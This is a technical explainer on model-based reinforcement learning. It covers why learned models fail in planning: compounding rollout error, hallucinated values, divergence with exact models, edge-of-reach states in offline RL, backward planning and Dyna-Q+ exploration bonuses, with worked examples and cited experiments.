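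In both bounds, $K$ can be the smaller of two constants, the model's and the environment's, so making the model smoother can lower the bounds. But a very smooth model cannot follow dynamics that change abruptly, so its one-step error rises. Asadi and colleagues saw this trade-off in Cart Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They fitted networks to 15,000 transitions and capped the size of the weights, which limits $K$. They then trained a policy entirely inside each learned model and ran it in the real task. An intermediate cap gave the best policy in both Cart Pole and a second task, Pendulum.

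The bound requires the one-step error to be at most $\Delta$ in *every* state, including states that occur only in simulation. This condition is hard to meet in practice because ordinary training measures the error only on real states. A model may therefore have a tiny error on its training data and still make very inaccurate predictions as soon as a rollout reaches states unlike those in the data.

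### Training the model on its own predictions

Mini-Golf, a toy game from Talvitie's *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014), shows how this happens. Each screen is a black-and-white image of 20 by 3 pixels. The agent chooses when to hit a ball, which knocks down a wall, bounces back, rebounds off the left edge and then rolls towards a pit. A moving cover closes the pit some of the time. The agent scores 1 if the cover is in place when the ball gets there and 0 otherwise.

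The model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the last two images. Patches nine pixels wide are enough for perfect prediction, but Talvitie gave the model patches seven pixels wide, which do not show whether the ball is about to hit the wall. The model occasionally makes a stray black pixel next to the ball, as if the ball were bouncing. Real images never contain such a pixel, so the model's training does not cover it. The model makes more stray pixels around the first one, and within a few steps the image is noise. An agent that planned with this model did no better than one that acted at random.

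Talvitie's remedy is *hallucinated replay*. Each stored training example consists of recent images and the real image that followed them. Hallucinated replay replaces one of the recent images with the model's own prediction of it and keeps the real next image as the target. The model thus learns to predict the correct next image from input that contains its own errors. In Mini-Golf, the model still produced the first stray pixel, but it had learned that lone black pixels turn white again.

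Agents that planned with these models played almost perfectly. Yet by the usual measure, one-step prediction accuracy from real images, the models were no better than the failed ones, and one variant was much worse. In this game at least, one-step accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a model was useful for planning.

Errors in unimportant parts of the image can do the same damage. In another version of the game, Talvitie added a display that showed the score at the end of each episode. The model could predict the game itself perfectly but not the display. The reward predictor had learned to use the display, which is completely reliable in real play, so planning failed when the simulated display flickered at random. After training with hallucinated replay, the reward predictor relied on features such as the ball's position, and planning worked again. The method was slightly worse than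 ordinary training when the model could learn the game exactly, and it did not help networks too small to learn anything useful.

In these experiments the agent planned at decision time, with 50 random rollouts of up to 80 steps for each action. This tests a model more harshly than one-step Dyna does, but the same problem can arise in any Dyna agent that uses long rollouts.

Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the theory. Imagine running the same actions in the environment and in the model. Let $s_t$ be the real state at step $t$ and $z_t$ the simulated one, and let $\hat P$ be the probability that the model gives to the real next state. The usual bound on the value error over a rollout of $T$ steps is

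$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (\gamma^t - \gamma^T)\; \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \hat P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Talvitie's bound starts each prediction from the simulated state instead:

$$2R_{\max} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^t\; \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \hat P(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big]$$

Under the conditions below, the new bound is never larger than the usual one. The usual bound counts every step after an error as lost, whereas the new one counts only the steps on which the model fails to get back to the real path. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a rollout has 15 steps, as in Talvitie's experiments, and the model is certain to be wrong on the first step but recovers at once, that error adds $13.9\,R_{\max}$ to the usual bound and $1.8\,R_{\max}$ to the new one.

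The first condition is that the environment is deterministic. Suppose instead that the environment flips a fair coin once and the result then stays the same forever. If the real coin lands heads and a perfect model samples tails, the model will correctly predict tails again at the next step. But the training target is heads, so training penalises a model that has no error. The second condition is that actions in the rollout do not depend on the state. A policy that chooses heads or tails at random and then leaves the coin alone would cause the same problem in a deterministic environment. Uniformly random actions satisfy this condition, but most Dyna agents choose simulated actions with their current policy, which depends on the state, so the tighter bound does not cover them.

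Talvitie tested the idea on Shooter, a simple game in which a spaceship fires at three targets for points, with extra points for hitting a bullseye. When the bullseyes moved, the model could not predict their motion from a single image, and with ordinary training whole targets soon dissolved in its rollouts. Hallucinated training produced a good policy with the same limited kind of model. When the bullseyes stood still, so that a perfect model was possible, ordinary training did better.

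The guarantee also requires a separate model for each step of the rollout. With one model for all steps, performance got worse as the training rollouts got longer, even when a perfect model was available. Talvitie traces this to a feedback loop. If the simulated image has lost its targets but the correct next image shows them, the model learns that targets can appear where there were none. It then produces worse images, which become its next training inputs. Short training rollouts reduced the problem, but there is no principled way to choose their length.

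Rewards need similar care, because a state that cannot occur has no correct reward. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) points out that even a perfect reward function could assign any number to a garbled image. A wrong image does no harm if its reward is about right, for example if the model still gives the reward for a bullet hitting a target. The paper proves a tighter bound that directly compares the rewards of the real and simulated sequences, under the same two conditions. In its experiments, planning could fail badly even with the game's true reward function, while a reward model that also learned from simulated images gave much better results.

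Researchers are still working on how to train models for long rollouts. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) tested several training losses on 18 dynamical systems. Some losses scored a whole sequence of predictions but gave the model the real state at each step. When the earlier layers of the network are held fixed and the score is the usual log-likelihood, this has the same solution as one-step training. Another loss fed the model its own predictions, and they found that multi-step training improved long-range accuracy. Under the usual log-likelihood, one large error can dominate an update, so training on the model's own rollouts could produce gradients orders of magnitude larger than with a score that limits the effect of each error. Talvitie's results suggest that long-range accuracy is a better sign for planning than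 one-step accuracy, but that improving it is not the same as improving decisions.

### Models that predict several steps at once

Another way to stop errors from compounding is never to use a prediction as an input to the model. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) train a separate function for each number of steps ahead. The third function, for example, takes the starting state and three actions and predicts the state after all three. Every prediction in a rollout starts from the same real state, and the agent uses the intermediate predictions only to choose the next action.

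In their bounds for a rollout of $H$ steps, the main error term grows with $H(H-1)/2$ for a one-step model, because an early error affects all the later rewards. For the multi-step model, it grows with $H-1$. For the 8-step rollouts in their experiments, these factors are 28 and 7. A second term, which reflects how hard it is to learn from longer action sequences, is the same for both models and grows with the square of $H$. They argue that this term is usually the smaller one.

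The one-step and multi-step models were each used to compute training targets for a critic, a form of background planning, in three small control tasks (Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander). Each target averaged five simulated rollouts. Over 100 runs, the multi-step model matched or outperformed the one-step model in all three tasks. The multi-step model takes more computation to train, but total running time less than doubled.

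A less visible drawback of the method is that its data cover few of the possible action sequences. Lunar Lander has four actions, so there are 65,536 possible sequences of eight, and each real episode shows the result of only one sequence from each starting state. The network must generalise to the rest. The main analysis also assumes a deterministic environment, and the paper leaves tasks with image inputs to future work.

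### Planning with averages in a random world

An expectation model, which predicts the average next state, can fail even when it predicts that average correctly. Asadi, Misra and Littman tested one on a grid with two ghosts that move at random. The agent loses a point whenever it shares a square with a ghost. A ghost that is equally likely to move left or right stays put on average, so the expectation model predicts that ghosts do not move, and a planner that uses it treats the square next to a ghost as safe. After 1,000 steps of experience, the agent that used this model did poorly, as did one that used a table, which could not generalise from so little data. An agent whose model learned several possible movements and the probability of each did better than both.

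How does this fit with the proof by Wan and colleagues that an expectation model loses nothing when the value function is linear? The proof depends only on the fact that a linear function of an average equals the average of the function:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}'\big] = \mathbf{w}^\top\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{x}'\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{x}'$ is the list of features describing the next state, and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights of the value function. If the features are the ghost's coordinates, no linear function of them can express the danger of sharing a square. But if the state has one feature for each square, equal to 1 when the agent and a ghost are both there and 0 otherwise, the average of that feature is the probability of a collision in that square, and a linear value function can account for the risk correctly.

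The expectation model suffices if the features contain every combination that matters for value. Wan and colleagues note that the features can be arbitrary nonlinear functions of what the agent observes, and a network can learn them, so requiring values to be linear in the features is less restrictive than it sounds. The hard part is then finding the features. There may be a great many, and the model has to predict the average of each one. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* proves the same equivalence when the agent also chooses its actions, as long as it plans with linear state values.

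Even then, planning may not converge. Wan and colleagues show that when the model takes an action as input, the solution depends on which states planning starts from, unlike in the single-policy case that Sutton and colleagues covered. Ordinary one-step updates can also diverge. With the best possible nonlinear expectation model, planning makes the same average update as off-policy learning from real data, so it is unstable in the same cases. On Baird's counterexample, a standard example of this instability, the value estimates grew without limit with both linear and nonlinear learned models.

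Their alternative, Gradient Dyna, changes the update to follow the gradient of a fixed error measure, and they proved that it converges for linear values even with an imperfect model. It needs more computation, which grows with the square of the number of features. It stayed stable on Baird's example. On two small tasks in which 30% of actions were random, it reached the same solution as a least-squares method that used the real data directly. With a worse model it would still converge, but to the wrong values.

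## Why can a small model error spoil the value estimates?

The bounds in the previous section apply to an agent that has planned until its values agree with its model. Most agents stop well before that. They plan from only some states, and because they use neural networks, each update also changes the values of similar states. Their values can then be far less accurate than you would expect from the model's accuracy, and the agents sometimes fail even with a perfect model.

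The cause is bootstrapping. A great deal depends on whether the agent ever corrects the value estimate inside each target.

### Learning from states that do not exist

BorderWorld is a grid with a goal in the centre and, around the edge, a border of squares that the agent cannot enter. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. A network trained on these moves will learn that "west" lowers the agent's x-coordinate by one, which is true almost everywhere. When the agent is next to the western border, the network is likely to predict that "west" moves it into the border.

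The prediction is wrong by only one square, but it can greatly distort the value estimates. Suppose every value estimate starts at 1 and the discount is 0.9. A planning update for "west" beside the wall has the target $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In a grid of 42 by 42 squares, the goal is about 20 moves away, so the best real action there is worth only $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14, and the agent now prefers to walk into the wall. Further planning passes the inflated value on to nearby squares, as 0.81, 0.73 and so on. Real experience never corrects the estimate for the border square, because the agent never stands there.

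Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call such estimates *hallucinated values*. The term also covers estimates for real states that the agent seldom visits. These estimates depend mostly on the network's initial weights and how it generalises. Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that an agent learns a worse policy when planning updates move the values of real states towards those of simulated states.

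A Dyna agent can avoid such updates because it does not have to simulate forwards. The models described so far are *forward models* (or successor models). A *backward model* (or predecessor model) takes a state and the action that led to it, and predicts the previous state. With either model, the agent can make one-step updates, which bootstrap from the neighbouring state, or multi-step updates, which add up the rewards along the simulated path and bootstrap from the state at its end. Aminmansour and colleagues compared all four combinations. In the table, R is a real state, X1 and X2 are the states a forward model predicts after it, and Y1 and Y2 are the states a backward model predicts before it, where Y2 comes before Y1.

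| Model and update | First planning update | Update after one more model step |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | R towards X1 | X1 towards X2 |
| Forward, multi-step | R towards X1 | R towards X2 |
| Backward, one-step | Y1 towards R | Y2 towards Y1 |
| Backward, multi-step | Y1 towards R | Y2 towards R |

Both forward variants immediately update a real state towards a simulated one. The one-step variant later updates X1, so a bad estimate there may eventually improve, but the multi-step variant only updates R and leaves the estimates for X1 and X2 unchanged. The first update in the backward one-step variant is safe, but Y2 may be a real square, whose value the agent then moves towards that of Y1, a square inside the border. Only the backward multi-step variant always bootstraps from a real state. For example, its target for Y2 is the two simulated rewards plus the discounted value of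 R. The number of steps has to grow with the path, because an update of fixed length would soon bootstrap from a simulated state again.

The backward variants still change the values of fictional states, and a network can generalize those changes to real states. Aminmansour and colleagues argue that this does less harm than updating a real state toward a misleading target, which directly changes an estimate the agent uses to act. A network with enough capacity can fit a strange value at a fictional state without changing its estimates much elsewhere.

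### Testing the hypothesis

Aminmansour and colleagues first tested the variants on BorderWorld, with a table of values and a model that was perfect except for its transitions into and within the border. All values started at 1. Each agent took 250,000 real steps and made one planning update per step for each of the four actions, and the results are averages over 30 runs. A fifth agent used the backward model for only one step, so it too updated only towards real states.

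The three variants that updated towards simulated states improved a little and then stalled. After 100,000 steps, their tables had high values beside the border, where there is no reward. The two agents that updated only towards real states had no such values and collected much more reward. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the experiment was designed to produce it, with a deliberate flaw in the model and optimistic starting values.

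The next tests used learned models on Catcher, Puddleworld and Cartpole, three standard tasks. The model was a network trained on 100,000 transitions from a trained agent that took a random action about half the time. The value function was linear in features taken from a trained DQN network. Its linear weights started at random, so some initial values were too high and others too low.

With the model fixed, the backward multi-step agent did best of the four variants. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the other three did worse than plain Q-learning. Since every agent also made the ordinary Q-learning updates, the planning updates must have made those three worse.

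In Cartpole, however, every variant except forward multi-step beat Q-learning, including two that update real states towards simulated ones. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest this is because every episode starts with the pole balanced. One-step updates near the start bootstrap from states where it is still balanced, so they reinforce values that are already about right.

The single-step backward agent never bootstraps from a simulated state, yet it did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld. In a grid-like task, value has to travel many steps back from the goal, and this agent moves it only one step at a time. So part of the backward multi-step agent's advantage probably comes from spreading rewards faster rather than from avoiding hallucinated values.

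The results were weaker when the model kept learning, with an update every 32 real steps. The backward multi-step agent still did best on Catcher and Puddleworld, but on Cartpole the variants performed more similarly. Continued training generally helped the forward variants more and made some of the backward ones much worse. On Cartpole, the forward one-step agent did well with single-step rollouts but very poorly with longer ones. That agent also updates real states towards simulated ones, so the hypothesis does not explain its success. Aminmansour and colleagues suspect that the step sizes they tried happened to suit it.

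The hypothesis therefore has clear support in a grid designed to demonstrate it and partial support in the other tasks. All of these tasks are small, and none of the experiments trained a deep value network from scratch.

### Divergence with an exact model

Hallucinated values begin with a wrong prediction, but planning can fail even when every prediction is correct. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states, whose features are 1 and 2, so their estimated values are again $w$ and $2w$. From either state, the next state is equally likely to be state 1 or state 2. The discount is 0.99 and all rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0.

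The average next feature is 1.5, so the average target is $0.99 \times 1.5w = 1.485w$ from both states. This has opposite effects on the two:

- At state 1, the estimate is $w$ and the error is $+0.485w$. The update pushes $w$ away from 0.
- At state 2, the estimate is $2w$ and the error is $-0.515w$. The update multiplies the error by the feature, 2, and so pushes $w$ towards 0 with a strength of $1.03w$.

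If a fraction $d$ of the planning updates start from state 1, the average change in $w$ for a step size $\alpha$ is

$$\alpha\,\big[0.485\,d - 1.03\,(1-d)\big]\,w = \alpha\,(1.515\,d - 1.03)\,w$$

The bracket is positive when $d$ is above 1.03/1.515, or about 68%. The environment visits each state half the time. With updates split the same way and a step size of 0.1, a weight of 1 shrinks to about 0.06 after 100 average updates. With 80% of updates from state 1, it grows to about 6 after 100 updates and to tens of millions after 1,000. The model is exact in both cases. The weight diverges in the second case because the agent starts its updates from a mix of states that differs from the mix its model would produce.

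When an agent has little data, it can end up with such a mix by chance, even without a strange search-control rule. In this example, at least seven of ten visits are to state 1 about 17% of the time. The chance of passing the threshold falls to about 6% with 20 visits and about 0.02% with 100.

Replaying the stored transitions is safer. Suppose that 80% of the states in a buffer are state 1. In a long enough record, about 80% of the stored next states are also state 1, since each next state is the starting point of the following transition. If that proportion holds after both states, the average next feature falls to 1.2, the target falls to $1.188w$, and the average change becomes $-0.174\alpha w$, so the weight shrinks. The stored proportions are wrong, but they are wrong in the same way for starting states and next states, a match that an exact model breaks.

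Van Hasselt and colleagues state the general result as two propositions about linear value estimates and one-step updates. Learning is stable if the agent replays transitions uniformly from a buffer of complete episodes, but it can diverge if the agent samples states from the same buffer and uses a learned model to generate what follows them. The model can predict states that are rare or absent in the buffer. The agent rarely or never starts an update from those states, but their values still change through generalisation when it updates others.

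This example doesn't contradict the proof by Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues that planning can start from any distribution of states, because that proof covers a *linear* model. The best linear fit to this example multiplies the feature by 0.9, and with that model every planning update shrinks $w$, whichever state it starts from. Planning is therefore stable with the linear model but not with the exact one, even though the linear model is much less accurate. It predicts a feature of 0.9 after state 1, when the true average is 1.5.

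The guarantee for replay applies only to evaluating the behaviour recorded in the buffer, not to Q-learning with a network. Sampling some transitions more often than others can also break the guarantee, as in prioritised replay. In practice, though, the model-based agent that van Hasselt and colleagues compared with replay on Atari games was stable enough to learn.

They list three ways to reduce the risk. An agent can run longer rollouts and also start updates from the simulated states. The starting states then match the model better, but the predictions become less realistic as the rollout continues. The agent can also use multi-step returns, which depend less on bootstrapping, or algorithms designed for off-policy learning, which mostly have guarantees only for linear value functions.

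### States that the agent never updates

Short rollouts limit compounding error, but they create a problem in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in its environment. The usual model-based method first trains a model on the dataset. It then uses the current policy to generate short rollouts in the model, starting from states in the dataset. Finally, it trains an actor and a critic on a mix of simulated and real transitions. This method comes from MBPO, an online Dyna agent whose critic can also fail on some tasks.

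If a dataset covers squares 0 to 2 of a long corridor and the agent moves at most one square per step, a three-step rollout from the dataset can reach square 5 only on its last step. The agent then sees transitions into square 5 but none out of it, so it uses the value of square 5 in the target for square 4 but never updates that value. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *edge-of-reach* for states that a rollout can reach on its final step but that no policy can reach sooner.

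Unlike BorderWorld's border squares, these states can be real, and the model can predict them correctly. The trouble comes from the last state of the rollout, where an arbitrary error passes back almost undiminished. Sims and colleagues show that an error $\epsilon$ at the end of a $k$-step rollout adds $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the estimate at step $t$. With a discount of 0.99 and a five-step rollout, an error of 10 at the end becomes an error of about 9.6 four steps earlier. The actor then picks the actions with the highest estimates, so it favours those the critic has overestimated. The policy moves towards the edge, and the rollouts collect more of the transitions that cause the problem.

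Sims and colleagues first noticed this when they replaced the learned models of existing methods with the true dynamics. They used the simulated running robots from D4RL, a collection of offline datasets. The scores below are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. MOBILE was the strongest existing method, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact model | RAVL, exact model |
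|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The first two columns differ in the penalty as well as the model. MOBILE lowers the value of simulated transitions when several learned models disagree about them. With the exact dynamics there is no disagreement, so this penalty disappears, as it does in other methods of the same kind. The collapse shows that the penalty was preventing a failure unrelated to model error. The penalty would help because models tend to disagree most about states far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be.

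With a learned model and no penalty, the value estimates on one Walker2d dataset rose past $10^{10}$. At a discount of 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about $10^8$ on every step. The model's rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true rewards, so the inflated values must have come from bootstrapping rather than from false rewards.

The most direct test used a small two-dimensional world, where the agent's action is simply added to its position. Episodes lasted 30 steps, but the agent trained on 10-step rollouts of an exact model, starting from a central square. Performance rose at first, then the policy began to aim at places it had no data on, and after about 160 epochs it collapsed. The final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Sims and colleagues then gave the critic the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, which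 made up 0.4% of the states in training. This fixed the problem completely.

An agent cannot look up correct values in a real task, so RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. The critics' estimates tend to differ for states they have never trained on, so using the lowest makes the targets more cautious there.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary Dyna agents. Unlike an offline agent, an agent that keeps acting can visit a state its critic overrates and learn its actual value. Sims and colleagues leave online learning to future work. They also note that learned models are very accurate on D4RL, which makes edge-of-reach errors stand out. On harder tasks, model errors may matter just as much.

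### Longer rollouts as a remedy

One response to errors that arise at the end of a short rollout is to make rollouts longer. A target built from an $H$-step rollout adds up $H$ simulated rewards and gives the final value estimate a weight of $\gamma^H$. At a discount of 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. A long rollout therefore relies much less on the critic and much more on the model. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes how short rollouts accumulate bias from bootstrapping, while long ones accumulate errors from the model.

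In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that long rollouts can work better than short ones. Their agent, NEUBAY, does not penalize uncertain transitions. It stops a rollout only when its 100 learned models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, which on most tasks allowed rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Its average score over 12 D4RL running datasets was 80.1. Three increasingly strict limits on disagreement shortened the rollouts and cut the average to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5. In the worst cases, scores fell almost to zero while the critic's estimates were far too high.

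This does not contradict the bounds on compounding error, because NEUBAY needs a model that stays reasonable over hundreds of steps. Ni and colleagues normalise the activations inside the network, which limits how far each prediction can move the state. Without normalisation, the size of the predicted states grew rapidly after about ten steps on the dataset they examined. Even with long rollouts, caution still helped on the medium Hopper dataset, where adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8.

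### Planning backwards

Backward planning is the other main reply. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed it before the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis was named, arguing that a bad backward prediction damages only the value of an imagined state. They tested it in a four-room grid, using tables for both the values and the models. They compared an agent that replayed stored transitions with one that used a forward model and one that used a backward model. In a second version of the grid, each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent to a random neighbouring square.

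The backward agent learned faster than the forward agent in both versions. In the first version, the backward agent kept pace with replay early on but then fell slightly behind, while the forward agent matched replay after 2,000 episodes. In the random version, the forward agent never reached the best policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues think this may be because their forward model drew the next state and the reward independently, which could produce combinations that never happen. If so, part of the backward agent's lead came from a flaw in that forward model.

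Their suggested explanation for the backward agent's late slowdown points to a deeper problem. A forward model answers a question about the environment alone: what happens if the agent takes this action here? The answer stays the same when the policy changes. A backward model has to say where the agent probably came from, and that depends on where the agent tends to go. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, show that this is true even when the model also receives the action. The probability that the agent was in $s$ before it took action $a$ and reached $s'$ is

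$$P(s \mid s', a) \;\propto\; d_\pi(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;p(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the policy $\pi$ spends in $s$. Only the last factor belongs to the environment.

Suppose the warehouse robot can enter the loading dock from a left bay or a right bay, using the same action. If its policy uses the left bay nine times out of ten, a correct backward model gives the left bay a probability of 0.9. If the robot then learns a better route and uses the right bay nine times out of ten, the correct probability for the left bay falls to 0.1, although the warehouse hasn't changed. A model fitted to all past data will be out of date. Early data also carry extra weight because an untrained agent takes longer to finish each episode and so records more transitions.

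Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty by collecting their models' training data with a fixed policy, and their strongest results for backward planning come from that setting. Some backward variants did worse when the model kept learning. This is consistent with the changing policy disturbing the model, though they did not test that explanation.

Backward models face another difficulty even when the policy is fixed. In a deterministic environment, each state and action has one successor but may have many predecessors. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of those predecessors, which may not be a possible state. When values are linear in the features, an ordinary forward expectation model is enough to evaluate a policy, but a backward one is not, because the predecessor's features affect both the error and the direction of the update. Chelu and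 colleagues show that the agent also needs the average product of every pair of features. With 100 features, that is a 100-by-100 matrix for each state it plans from.

Backward planning can also diverge. In the two-state example, if the agent samples a real state as the target and an exact backward model supplies the state before it, each predecessor is equally likely. By the same arithmetic as before, the value estimates then diverge once *state 2* makes up more than about 68% of the sampled states, whereas earlier the danger was oversampling the other state.

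Whether backward planning is worth these drawbacks depends partly on the shape of the task. Chelu and colleagues compared backward and forward planning on chains of states arranged in layers. Backward planning did better when 500 states led into 50 and those led into 5, because one discovery at the end was useful for many earlier states. Forward planning did better when 5 states led into 50 and then 500, because an early state's value depended on many possible outcomes, which a forward model could average over. They also found that, in a small maze, random transitions and model errors harmed backward planning less than forward planning.

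The state where planning started also mattered. When the agent learned from each real transition as well as from planning, backward planning worked best from the state the agent had just left, whose value had just changed, and forward planning worked best from the state it had just reached. An agent that learned only from planning did better with the opposite choices.

Later evidence is similarly mixed. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work in which backward models generalised better than forward ones in offline learning. However, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes backward planning as much less popular than forward planning in modern model-based agents.

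## Does new real experience correct the model?

Many of the failures described so far came from models that had stopped learning. A Dyna agent keeps fitting its model to new experience, so each real step can correct the model. If planning sends the agent towards a reward that isn't there, the agent arrives, finds nothing and updates the model. Letting the model keep learning generally helped the forward-planning agents tested by Aminmansour and colleagues. But real experience never exposes some errors, and others persist after thousands of visits.

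### Two changes to a maze

Sutton tested the idea in 1990 with mazes that changed after the agent had learned them. He compared Dyna-AHC, Dyna-Q and a variant called Dyna-Q+, each with ten planning updates per real step, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

In the first test, a short path to the goal was open for the first 1,000 steps. Sutton then blocked it, opened a longer path elsewhere, and ran the agents for another 2,000 steps. Both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. Dyna-AHC collected almost no reward after the change.

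The agent corrected the wrong entry in its model the first time it hit the new barrier, when the table recorded that the move now led nowhere. Correcting the values took longer. Suppose the blocked move was worth 0.8, the highest value in its square, with a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 1. The agent stays in the same square after hitting the barrier, so the move's value drops to 0.9 times 0.8, or 0.72. The next update lowers it to about 0.65, and it keeps falling until another move has a higher value. Neighbouring squares keep each other's outdated values high in the same way, which probably accounts for part of the 800 steps. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a textbook chapter that discusses both mazes, describes the agents wandering behind the barrier until they found the opening.

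The second test began with only a long path. After 3,000 steps, Sutton opened a shortcut without changing the long path. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. The other two agents kept using the long path, which still worked as their models predicted. More planning made them less likely to find the shortcut, because it strengthened their preference for the long path.

Occasional random moves rarely lead the agent to a shortcut. An agent that acts at random one time in ten, with four moves to choose from, makes any particular wrong move about one time in forty. If the shortcut starts three squares off the usual route, the agent needs three such moves in a row, because its policy would otherwise send it back toward that route. That happens about once in 64,000 attempts.

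Dyna-Q+ solves this with a bonus for actions it has not tried recently. Its updates replace the reward $r$ with

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{n(s,a)}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of real steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. Suppose the best known move from a square is worth 0.5, the discount is 0.95, and the model predicts that another move runs into a wall. Without the bonus, the target for that other move is $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$, so the agent never chooses it. The bonus has to exceed 0.025 to change that. With $\kappa = 0.001$ this takes 625 steps, and the agent then goes to check whether the wall is still there. The bonus also spreads backwards through the values like any other reward, so the agent can plan a long trip to test a distant move.

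*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* set $\kappa$ to 0.0001 when it re-ran the blocked maze. In the example above, a bonus that small would take 62,500 steps to have an effect. If $\kappa$ is large, the agent keeps checking walls that have not moved. Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent earned slightly less than plain Dyna-Q before the shortcut opened, and in a maze that never changes it would eventually fall behind. He suggested that a second learning process could adjust $\kappa$ to suit how often the environment changes. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Sutton's work with the first use of an exploration bonus, which many later methods also use.

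### Why one kind of error comes to light

The two mazes show a general asymmetry. Let $V(\pi)$ be the real value of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ its value in the model. Planning picks a policy $\hat\pi$, and the best real policy is $\pi^*$. The loss from planning with the model is

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

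If the agent has planned fully, $\hat\pi$ is the best policy according to the model, so the middle bracket is zero or negative and any loss must come from the other two. The last bracket is how much the model overestimates the value of the chosen policy. The agent tests this estimate every time it acts, as when it walked into the new barrier. The first bracket is how much the model underestimates the value of a better policy. The agent never follows that policy, so it never tests this estimate. In the shortcut maze, all of the loss came from underestimation, and every step the agent took matched its model's predictions.

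An agent that only follows its own plans can correct optimistic errors in its model but may keep pessimistic ones indefinitely. Even correcting optimistic errors is less certain than the first maze suggests, because a neural network whose predictions improve in one region may get worse in another, and planning will then move the agent there.

### Model exploitation

Planning also unintentionally favors plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose ten plans are each worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 6.5 but deliver 5. Searching more plans increases this overestimate, and with 1,000 plans the best will appear to be worth about 8.2.

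*Model exploitation* is a policy's drift towards behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. It resembles the upward bias caused by the maximum in a Q-learning target, but the search here covers whole policies.

A model can have low prediction error on its training data and still be very inaccurate on the states a new policy visits. Suppose the model is nearly perfect except in one region, where it is completely wrong, and that region supplies one in a thousand training examples. The L1 distance there is 2, the maximum, but the average over the training data is only about 0.002. If planning finds a false reward in that region and the new policy spends half its time there, the average error on the states it visits is about 1, or 500 times higher.

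Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this ratio into a bound. "Agnostic" means that they did not assume any available model could match the real system exactly. For a model fitted once to a fixed set of data, the chosen policy falls short of any other policy $\pi'$ by at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\epsilon$$

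Here $\epsilon$ is the average L1 error on the training data, $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the loss from imperfect planning, and $H$ contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ from the simulation lemma. The number $c_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all state–action pairs, of how often policy $\pi$ visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the training data. In the example above, $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 500.

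No method can avoid $c_{\pi'}$, because an agent cannot match a policy that spends its time where there is almost no data. But $c_{\hat\pi}$ depends on the policy that planning produces, which isn't known until planning has finished. Ross and Bagnell expected it to be large in practice, since planning steers towards thinly sampled regions that look good under the model. With a single batch of data, the only safeguard is to sample everywhere evenly, and the amount of data this takes grows with the size of the environment.

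### Collecting data with the current policy

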